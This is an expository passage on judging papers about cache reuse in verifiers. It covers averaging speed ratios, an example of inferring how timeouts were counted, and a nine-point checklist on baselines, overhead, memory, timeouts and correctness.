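The geometric mean is better than the arithmetic mean for averaging ratios. If a cache doubles the speed of one query and halves the speed of another, the arithmetic mean of the speed ratios is 1.25. Inverting the ratios also gives a mean of 1.25, so the verifier appears faster both with and without the cache. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. However, it gives every query equal weight, so it can hide a large gain or loss on the few queries that take most of the time.

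A reader can sometimes work out how a paper treated timeouts. In the radius search, the cached version left 815 of 1,000 digits unfinished. If both versions had counted every unfinished digit at the same time limit, the cached average would have been at least 81.5% of that limit. The uncached average could not have exceeded the limit, so the speed-up would have been at most 1.23. The published speed-up is 1.35, so the averages must either omit the unfinished digits or count them in some other way.

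### A checklist for papers on reuse

1. Baseline: look for the same solver with only the cache switched off, and for the fastest available solver on the same queries.
2. Ablation: the paper should switch off each new feature separately. Keeping the network in memory, choosing splits differently and searching for counterexamples can all save time without a cache.
3. Hit rate: check that it is a share of all queries, not only the proved ones, and that the paper also gives the work saved per hit.
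4. Overhead: the total should include building, recording, lookups and rechecks. If the cache needs many queries to recover these costs, the paper should give the number.
5. Memory: look for peak use and how it grows with the number of queries. Runs that exhaust memory should count as unsolved.
6. Slower cases: the paper should give their number and the worst slowdown.
7. Timeouts and exclusions: check how many queries each version solved, which queries the average covers, and whether the result changes when the excluded ones return.
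8. Workload: the order of the queries and the mix of SAT and UNSAT answers should resemble real use.
9. Correctness: look for a comparison with fresh runs, tests with known answers, and a statement of the arithmetic that the proofs cover. A paper should investigate every disagreement, including those where the cached answer was UNSAT and the fresh run timed out.
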